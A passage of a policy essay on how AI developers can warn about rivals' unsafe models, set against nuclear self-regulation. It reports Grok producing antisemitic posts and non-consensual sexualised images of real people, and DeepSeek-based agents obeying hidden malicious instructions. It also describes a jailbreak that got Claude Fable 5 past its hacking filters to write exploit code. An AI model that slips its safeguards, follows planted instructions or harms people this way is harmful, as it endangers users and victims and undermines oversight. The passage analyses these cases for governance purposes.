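Philadelphia Electric had meanwhile placed six General Electric engineers on the operating shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers tried to tell management what they saw, and when that failed they went to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's internal interviews produced further allegations of video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

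Even the shutdown did not immediately change the company's leadership. In August 1987 Pate warned a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan left its basic approach to management unchanged. The inspectors again gave the plant a 5 at their next inspection. When they presented further criticisms in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised.

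Pate set out this history in a confidential letter to the board committee on 11 January 1988. He faulted senior management for disciplining the operators while holding nobody at headquarters responsible. He also asked that every director receive the letter, and that the company give copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January and accepted that management was responsible. Austin resigned five days later, and the chairman and chief executive, J. Lee Everett, retired in April. Three Mile Island Alert, a watchdog group, attributes Everett's departure directly to INPO's criticism.

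Trout, citing Rees, says INPO orchestrated the removal of the two executives by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Pate's letter suggests a more open method, since he asked the company itself to pass it on. Either way, his criticism led to changes in top management only after he took it to people with power over those executives. By then the shutdown was costing the company about $5 million a month in replacement electricity.

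The NRC's early warnings did no more good than INPO's. The NRC had also criticised management's defensive attitude in a report in June 1986, and its chairman had met the chief executive privately that November. Unlike INPO, the NRC had the power to close the plant, so the case does not simply show that regulators' warnings work better than private ones.

### What the AI industry lacks

Ellis (2015), INPO's former head, explained in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* why the model works and why other industries have trouble copying it. Chief executives take part personally, and bad grades affect a company's insurance premiums. Utilities also mostly served their own regions, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from one another.

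Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is a mutual owned by the utilities it insures, so they all have an interest in not paying for a badly run plant. It sells cover only to members of INPO and uses INPO's inspections when setting premiums. A utility that left INPO to escape criticism would also lose this insurance.

| What INPO relies on | Whether frontier AI has it |
|---|---|
| Every US nuclear utility is a member | No. Six developers take part in the Forum's exchange, voluntarily |
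| Experts from other companies inspect each plant | No. The Forum's agreement covers exchanging information, not inspections |
| Chief executives and the insurer see a grade for each plant | No, although firms have begun joint work on a severity scale for jailbreaks |
| An industry-owned insurer requires membership | No. Developers can buy insurance, but not on this condition |
| A regulator can close a plant | In part. Some governments can restrict a model, but developers need no operating licence like a reactor's |
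| Operators compete little and have few secrets | No. Developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods |

Developers could close some of these gaps by agreeing to inspections or setting up a mutual insurer, and Trout proposes that governments make insurance compulsory partly to push them into a mutual. Competition between developers would be harder to remove. Although a utility gave away nothing of value when it told a distant counterpart about a faulty valve, an AI developer that explains how it found a rival's flaw may reveal something about its own research.

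A shared interest in avoiding disaster is probably not enough by itself to make firms police one another. From 1975, US law required every nuclear operator to help pay for a major accident at any other operator's plant, but the operators did not create an effective system for policing one another until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI developers may be just as slow, even if they expect to suffer from one another's accidents.

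### Protecting the members instead of the public

Critics of industry self-regulation worry that a group of firms will protect its members' reputations without making them any safer. The chemical industry is their best example. Its US trade association started the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

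The Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports King's finding that the programme neither attracted more responsible firms nor led its members to improve. But after it began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the share prices of the others, and Barnett and King give the programme credit for this. King and Lenox say such a programme can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless firms look alike, so outsiders can no longer tell which ones to put pressure on. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum could have the same effect if customers or officials took it as evidence that a developer was safe.

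The nuclear industry did better on safety, but it also kept information from the public. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging facts about both began to come out in court. Other nuclear operators pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. GAO found that about 12 times over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public notice about a possible safety problem because INPO had already alerted the industry in confidence. In one case, incorrectly set relief valves had caused problems at three plants. Engineers at other plants knew to check their valves, but people living near those plants were not told that the problem might be more widespread. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices even when INPO had already told the industry.

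Nuclear operators had to report significant events to the NRC, which made those reports public, so INPO's confidential discussions supplemented a public record. AI has no comparable record. California's incident reports, for example, are exempt from public records requests. Even with the nuclear industry's public record, Pennsylvania's government struggled to get information about Peach Bottom. It tried for months to persuade Philadelphia Electric to hand the information over, then ordered the company and INPO to release their files in September 1988. The company appealed, and the state obtained access only in February 1989, shortly before the plant restarted.

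### Antitrust

Competition law makes it risky for rival companies to coordinate, even for a good reason. Telling a competitor that its model has a jailbreak is unlikely to cause much trouble, provided the conversation stays away from prices, customers and launch plans. An agreement among the six largest developers to hold back their models until all had passed a certain test would be riskier, because it could look like a deal to restrict supply. A joint refusal to do business with a developer they considered reckless could look like one too. The Forum built legal safeguards into its exchange to comply with antitrust law, and this may be one reason the exchange's scope is so narrow.

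The law may prevent such a club from using the sanctions that would make it effective. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, but note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties an industry can impose on its members. Trout suggests that a well-designed insurance mandate could protect cooperation on safety from antitrust claims. Without such protection, AI developers can warn a careless competitor in confidence, but they have few lawful ways to punish it together. INPO had less need to impose penalties itself, since the insurer could raise a plant's premiums and the NRC could close it.

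## The case for telling the government in confidence

AI developers have few lawful ways to act together to punish a careless competitor, but a government can order it to stop. Officials can also demand records that no competitor would see, and have their own experts test the model. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, operators kept sleeping on duty despite years of private criticism from the industry, and the plant closed only when the federal regulator ordered it to.

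Officials can also act on a dangerous finding without publishing it. Suppose a company discovers that a rival's model will help attackers break into hospital networks. If the company publishes the finding, attackers learn which model to try, but if it tells only the rival, the hospitals learn nothing until the rival decides to tell them. A government could order the rival to restrict the model, and could itself tell the hospitals which systems to disconnect without revealing how the attack works. Bank supervisors similarly deal with a weak bank without announcing its problems.

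The warner does not have to judge alone how serious its finding is. Government specialists can repeat the test and compare the result with intelligence agencies' information about foreign hackers, which no private company has.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials acted on good evidence, and an order to withdraw a product can do a lot of harm if they did not. Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the most important test of this channel so far. Officials responded within a day, and people still disagree about whether the response was justified.

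### From release to shutdown

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters meant to block help with hacking.

Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had let a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of links to China use an earlier Mythos model, although Anthropic cut off the company's access when they asked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls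 before Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the planned date several times, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials did not object.

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week and found a way to make it do a kind of security work that its filters were set to block. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, considered it unclear when Amazon first made contact or why it decided to test the safeguards.

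On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks threatened banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, he stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

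Most of what is known about Friday comes from unnamed people on the two sides. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* that Bessent, the White House chief of staff, the national cyber director and others met that morning to decide what to do. A White House official said they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof".

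An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. People close to Anthropic describe a much shorter warning, saying that officials first asked for Dario Amodei, the chief executive, at around noon Eastern Time and that he was on the phone within 75 minutes. They say that a caller at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing an unexplained "national security threat".

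Amodei spoke with about half a dozen senior officials over three calls. He argued that the bypass affected one behaviour and did not remove the model's safeguards in general. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

The Commerce Department's order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the letter gave no specific details of the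 concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., three days after the release.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

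### How dangerous the bypass was

Officials thought Anthropic had dismissed a serious warning. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Reuters. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had maintained from the start that the issue wasn't real and that it would do nothing about it.

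The officials had some reason to be more worried about Fable 5 than about other models. Anthropic had said repeatedly that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the public, and only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5. If Amazon's researchers could get past the filters in one place within days of the release, someone else might get further.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. Anthropic said in a public statement on the night of the order that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also said that the flaws shown in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

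Anthropic later published the results of more careful tests. Three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that had been on the market for months.

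Anthropic chose and ran these tests itself, but anyone with access to Amazon's report could repeat them. They make it hard to argue that the results in the report gave attackers anything new. They address the officials' wider worry less well, because they cover only what Fable 5 produced for Amazon's researchers, not what a determined attacker might have got from it with more work. Anthropic replies that its own teams, the US and British governments and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and that no tester found a universal jailbreak.

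Many security experts took Anthropic's side, and by 15 June about 100 had signed an open letter calling for the government to withdraw the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised it. The signatories acknowledged that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but said other models could do it too, and that security teams already used them for this every day. They argued that taking the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were improving was itself dangerous. The signatories had the expertise to judge whether the finding was new, but they had also lost a useful tool.

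Katie Moussouris, the security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report, also signed the letter. She wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and that trying to would only make the model worse for defenders. But Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which is the kind of damage Moussouris had predicted.

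The new filter supports part of each side's argument. Anthropic could do something about the bypass, as officials had insisted. But the work took about two weeks, so a demand to fix the problem in 90 minutes was in practice a demand to withdraw the model.

### What remains disputed

It is unclear whether Amazon volunteered its warning. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy happened to mention the bypass on a call about another subject. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for general views on the model and Jassy brought up the specific finding. The difference matters because a government that asks one developer to test another's model has started an investigation,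 and the tester is part of it rather than an outsider who happened to notice a problem. Amazon's commercial interest in the outcome also looks different depending on whether it volunteered the warning or was asked for it.

Officials have given different answers about who checked the evidence. The White House official named the NSA. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard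 to see how their work could have justified the order. The government has not published an evaluation that would settle the matter.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That suspicion would explain the legal ground cited in the letter better than Amazon's finding does. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. If the suspicion did influence the decision, the company spent the afternoon arguing about the jailbreak without a chance to address that concern.

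Anthropic and the administration also disagree about what the government had agreed to before the release. Anthropic says officials explicitly approved it. An administration official complained that the company knew someone might jailbreak the model and released it anyway. Anthropic had said publicly at launch that this could happen, and it believes no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak. If the officials approved the release knowing this, the discovery of a narrow jailbreak three days later should not have surprised them.

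### What the warned developer is owed

Anthropic's chief executive did speak to the officials making the decision, but the company had a few hours to answer an allegation that nobody in government had put in writing. It could respond in any detail only because it had a copy of a report that it believed was the basis for the order. A developer whose accuser had gone straight to the government might have had nothing to examine, and would have been unable to say whether other models could do the same thing, which became Anthropic's main defence. Anthropic still could not answer the other companies that had called officials, because neither their names nor what they said became public.

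Article 94 of the EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models the procedural rights that EU law already gives companies selling other regulated products. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure against a company and normally give it at least 10 working days to respond before acting. In urgent cases, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. A similar rule in the United States would have let officials restrict Fable 5 on 12 June if they really thought the danger was immediate, but they would have had to produce their evidence soon afterwards.

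Developers also need to know in advance what will get a model withdrawn. Anthropic could hardly have predicted the order from existing export rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that giving someone remote access to software was not an export. The law firm knew of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on the grounds cited in the letter. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models and expressly did not authorise a licensing requirement for new ones.

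Being possible to jailbreak would not work as a standard, because every leading model can be jailbroken. Officials told Axios that they did not regard other models as national security threats, because none reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. This is closer to a rule, but a developer would need to know how the government measures that level. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks was partly an attempt to supply such a measure. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish technical thresholds in an existing category of its export control list.

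The government has so far classified its benchmark for deciding which models need special treatment, and it has not published its framework for reviewing them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warnings that this secrecy may let officials quietly decide who gets a head start in the AI race. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers. But a government can keep test questions secret and still publish the result a model must not exceed, how long a developer has to respond, and which official decides.

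Kessler told the House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. The government had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Unlike an ordinary licence application, such a letter does not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments. That makes it quick to issue, but fewer people have a chance to notice a mistake.

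On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked the Commerce Department for its reasons. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when the model could return. The department could answer most of these questions without describing the bypass. When the department lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited its evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That wording implies the risk had fallen, presumably because of the new filter, but does not explain how large it had been.

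A court might have examined the evidence. Legion, a small company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government because it had built its work around Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers. Its filing described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion dropped the suit once the government had lifted the controls, so the case produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful. Customers such as Legion also suffer when officials act on a weak warning, and they have even less opportunity to object beforehand.

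Fair procedure would also help keep a warning confidential. Within two days of the order, journalists had named Amazon and Jassy as the source. By Monday Moussouris had published a description of the technique to show that it was harmless. Neither disclosure seems to have done much damage, but a more serious jailbreak could easily have become public the same way. A developer that thinks officials have treated it unfairly will defend itself in public, and it can't easily do that without discussing the evidence. An independent reviewer with access to secret material could let it make its case privately.

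The speed of the order may also deter other companies from reporting problems. Jassy had raised a concern about the whole industry, and it is unclear whether he expected the government to act against one company within a day. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their own models. A company might reasonably hesitate to mention a small problem, in its own model or anyone else's, if it cannot predict how officials will respond.

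### Formal channels for reporting another developer

Jassy gave his warning by phone, which left no public record of what Amazon asked for or how certain it was. A formal channel could require whoever gives a warning to put the evidence in writing, but the existing channels in Europe and the United States would not have suited Amazon's report well.

| Channel | Who may report another developer | What stays confidential | What officials must publish |
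|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 89 | Companies that build on the model | Trade secrets and security-sensitive information | Nothing about the complaint |
| EU AI Act, Article 90 | The Act's scientific panel | Trade secrets and security-sensitive information | Nothing about the alert |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone, if the event is a "critical safety incident" | The report, which is exempt from public records requests | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
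| US clearinghouse | Nobody expressly; it handles software flaws | Unclear, as officials had published no rules by late July 2026 | Nothing under the executive order |

**The European Union.** A complaint to the European Commission under Article 89 of the AI Act must describe the facts, name the legal duties the developer allegedly broke and explain why the complainant believes it broke them. Amazon could have complained about Fable 5 if it had built a product on the model, but a narrow jailbreak would not by itself have shown that Anthropic broke the law. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them and reduce serious risks, but it does not require them to make jailbreaks impossible.

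Article 89 is better suited to a complaint that a developer skipped its tests, which neither software disclosure rules nor the Frontier Model Forum's agreement handles well. The Commission can demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. But a customer may be reluctant to complain about a supplier it depends on.

A competitor that does not build on the model can only try to persuade the Act's scientific panel to send an alert under Article 90. The panel's members are independent experts, so they can filter out weak or self-interested claims before the Commission gets involved. But under Article 90 the competitor cannot require the panel to consider its evidence or to explain a decision not to act.

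California's Office of Emergency Services provides a form for reporting critical safety incidents, with space for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model that the developer was using internally. The law requires the office to review frontier developers' reports and does not limit this duty to reports about their own models. Read literally, it therefore also requires the office to review a developer's warning about a rival.

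The law protects the confidentiality of reports more clearly than it protects the public. The office and the state's Attorney General may pass reports to the governor, legislators, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Nothing requires them to tell the developer's customers. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation by a large developer, but the law doesn't empower the office to take a model offline.

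Amazon's report would not have qualified anyway, because it described only a jailbreak. State laws also do not cover a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Trump's executive order of 2 June also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers finding and confirming flaws, ranking them by urgency and distributing fixes. It does not mention jailbreaks, missing safety tests or reports about another AI developer's conduct.

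The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it had begun receiving reports. The White House would not name the participating companies, according to Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). Participation is voluntary. Senator Mark Warner told Bessent that relying on volunteers would put the banking system and national security at risk, and Bessent said the order balanced innovation and safety well, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

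Gold Eagle collects flaw reports generated with AI and sends some of them to CERT/CC's existing coordination platform, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains. CERT/CC already accepts some anonymous reports and has worked with software makers for decades. But by 29 July, the government had published no guidance on how companies should take part or how it would protect their submissions.

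A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may fill part of this gap. It exempts reports that meet its conditions from public records requests and protects their senders from some legal claims, including antitrust claims. K&L Gates warns that companies should not assume a report sent through CERT/CC's university-run platform will qualify. The protections were due to expire on 30 September. The House approved an extension until 11 December, according to *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026).

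Independent researchers have weaker protection. Under Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but any administration can change that policy. And a developer could still sue a researcher who tested its model without permission and reported the results to the government.

The government's separate framework for reviewing new models lets developers offer their own models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, but it is not a complaints channel either. After the Fable 5 case, Anthropic also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks of its models. Both arrangements depend on the developer coming forward. Axios reported in September that Congress had not passed a law on which AI incidents companies must report, who should investigate them or how long an investigation may take.

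A company in Amazon's position would therefore probably still have to call an official it knew, which is much easier for Amazon than for a small firm or a university laboratory. The company could avoid some of the confusion of June 2026 by putting its evidence in writing and sending the same document to the developer. Before calling, it could also test whether other models can do the same thing, a comparison Anthropic had to make after its model was offline.

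## The case for saying it in public

Someone who knows no senior officials can still publish a warning. Supporters of public warnings think publishing is often better even for people who do.

A public warning can reach everyone able to act on it, including the developer's own employees, who can then raise the matter at work without leaking anything. Someone who warns in private has to guess who those people are, and will miss anyone they have never heard of.

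Outsiders can also test a public claim. When a researcher says publicly that a chatbot will give advice on chemical weapons, other experts can check whether it does, and the developer can reply to the same audience. Outsiders cannot do this with the evaluation behind the order against Fable 5, which is unpublished.

Supporters add that all other developers can learn from a public complaint what people will expect of them. They also say that a public complaint leaves a dated record outsiders can cite, unlike the two OpenAI employees' private emails about monitoring.

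### When everyone knows that everyone knows

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis analysed the idea in 1969 to explain how people settle on conventions. Common knowledge matters here because many responses to an unsafe developer work only if several people act together. Private warnings can give all of them the same fact without giving any of them a reason to expect the others to act.

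As an invented example, suppose two hospitals use the same model, and its developer will run a missing safety test only if both threaten to leave. If both do, each hospital gains $200,000 in avoided risk. A hospital that threatens alone achieves nothing and loses a discount worth $300,000. If a hospital thinks the other will join in with probability *p*, its expected gain from making the threat, in thousands of dollars, is:

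200*p* − 300(1 − *p*) = 500*p* − 300

This is positive only if *p* is above 60%. Now suppose an official privately tells both hospitals that the developer skipped the test. The first hospital doesn't know whether the second was told and puts the chance at 50%, so it stays quiet. The second reasons the same way, so neither acts even though both know about the problem.

Telling the first hospital that the second also knows does not solve this, because the first still doesn't know whether the second knows that the first was told. If the second thinks there is only an even chance that the first was told, it will keep quiet, and the first can work this out and keep quiet too. Each further private message settles one doubt but leaves another about whether the other hospital knows of that message. A front-page story removes all these doubts at once, because each hospital reads it and knows the other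 has almost certainly read it too.

A legislator who learns something in a confidential briefing cannot cite it in a debate, and an employee with doubts about a launch may not know that colleagues share them.

Common knowledge makes joint action possible but does not guarantee it. If each hospital reads the story and expects the other to do nothing, both will still stay quiet. A public warning therefore works better when it includes a specific request, since people can then expect one another to press for the same thing.

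### Criticising conduct without publishing an exploit

The danger of helping attackers is a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but it hardly applies to a complaint that a company skipped its safety tests. Test results fall between the two. A tester can report how often a familiar jailbreak worked on a model without printing the prompt, and an attacker who already knew the technique learns only that it works well on this one. The report does little harm if the weakness is already obvious and more if few people had noticed it.

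None of the public warnings described below depended on publishing a new method of attack, so they are evidence about public criticism of developers and give little support for posting an unpatched exploit.

### Grok 4's missing safety documents

xAI released its model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after its chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic messages on X. Safety researchers at two competitors objected publicly within days, as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*.

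Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, wrote that he had not wanted to post about a competitor but that "it's not about competition". He complained that xAI had published no system card, the document describing how a developer tested a model for safety. He also said that Grok offered advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called Grok's launch "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers.

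Both researchers clearly implied that xAI should test its models before release and publish a report of the results, though neither formally demanded it. Barak named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as companies that publish such reports. Marks admitted that Google and OpenAI had problems too (both had released models before their system cards were ready) but said they at least did some testing and documented it. Public criticism of this kind also puts pressure on the critics' own employers, since OpenAI would find it embarrassing to skip a system card after one of its researchers had called this irresponsible.

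Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" that the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. The exchange produced a specific claim from xAI's side, but outsiders could not check it without the documents.

On 20 August, about six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and a fuller version of its risk management framework. The card covered the model's refusals of harmful requests, its tendency to deceive or flatter users, and its knowledge of subjects useful for weapons or cyberattacks. The timing suggests that the criticism helped. But xAI had already missed its own May deadline for the final framework, and a card published in August does not by itself show that xAI ran the tests before the July launch.

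Better documents did not improve xAI's reputation for safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven independent experts grade nine AI companies, credits xAI with publishing a fuller framework but gives it a failing grade and moves it from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers found "gaping holes" in its tests, including no data on whether its models could carry out AI research. They also found no procedure connecting a dangerous result to a decision about release. Barak and Marks had complained mainly about missing documents, and although xAI supplied documents, it is much less clear that the company became more careful.

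### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or even less clothing, and post the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. Keeping the problem secret would not have protected anyone, because the requests, the images and often the victims' names were already public.

Governments responded publicly and quickly. On 2 January 2026 India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about the images, and French ministers referred the matter to prosecutors. Three days later a European Commission spokesman called the output illegal and appalling, and Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, demanded an explanation. Officials wanted X to remove the images, explain how its safeguards had failed and stop Grok from making more.

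X first limited the image feature in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, on 9 January. The British prime minister's office called this insulting to victims because it turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. On 14 January, the day California's attorney general announced another investigation, X said it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers.

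A private exchange with one regulator could easily have ended with the first measure. Because the dispute was public, victims, journalists and officials in several countries could see within hours that paying users still had the feature. They could also check the second measure. Reuters journalists tested Grok in the following weeks and found that it still sometimes produced sexualised images of people, even when told they had not consented.

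The Grok case is weaker evidence that publicity alone works. The officials who criticised X could also fine or block it, and two governments did block Grok before X made the larger change. Outside researchers who published the same complaint would not have had those powers. Publicity probably sped up the process, because each government could see what the others were doing and no regulator had to confront the company alone.

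### Testing Chinese models in public

CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared them with American models on ability, cost, security and political bias.

In security tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they read while doing a task for a user. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI later published evaluations of other Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

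CAISI aimed its warning at users more than at DeepSeek. That made sense, because people can download DeepSeek's models and nobody can recall the copies. A company that knows its agent is easy to hijack can choose another model or keep the agent away from its email and files. The open release also lets independent researchers repeat the tests without anyone's permission.

There is little sign that DeepSeek responded. The Future of Life Institute found that the company still had not published a safety framework by June 2026, and gave it a failing grade. DeepSeek may have made its models more resistant to attack without saying so, but customers in China and elsewhere do not appear to have demanded it. A public warning from a government that treats the developer's country as a rival may do little to persuade the people best placed to put pressure on the developer.

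The evaluation also had a commercial message. When the Commerce Department released it, Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had compared price and performance along with security, so readers could take it as either a safety warning or an advertisement for American models. The test results may be accurate, but the presentation gave DeepSeek's defenders an easy reason to dismiss them.

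A government can also stop evaluations from being published. In June 2026 the US government told CAISI to stop publishing them, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #172*. Officials may have had security reasons, but customers choosing between models lose evidence that few private organisations have the staff to replace.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technology executives published the MisAnthropic Statement, in which they wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco led by Hendrycks, organised the statement. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics.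 Some signatories want AI development to slow down, while others want it to go as fast as possible.

The coalition mainly complained that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. In its accompanying announcement, the Center for AI Safety added that the company had weakened its safety policy in February and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

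Much of the evidence for these charges is public. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic's filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps to build the next. The policy change is also undisputed. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it not to train or release models beyond certain levels of risk without specified protections, even if that meant pausing while competitors continued. The February version dropped this unilateral commitment. Anthropic now promises to consider a delay if it is in the lead and thinks that going ahead would materially increase the risk of catastrophe, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026).

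The lobbying charge is more contested. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic resisted bills including California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. Exame notes that Anthropic proposed changes to SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but didn't formally endorse it. Exame also notes that Anthropic publicly supported California's SB 53, which became law. The Center for AI Safety replies that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would constrain its plans.

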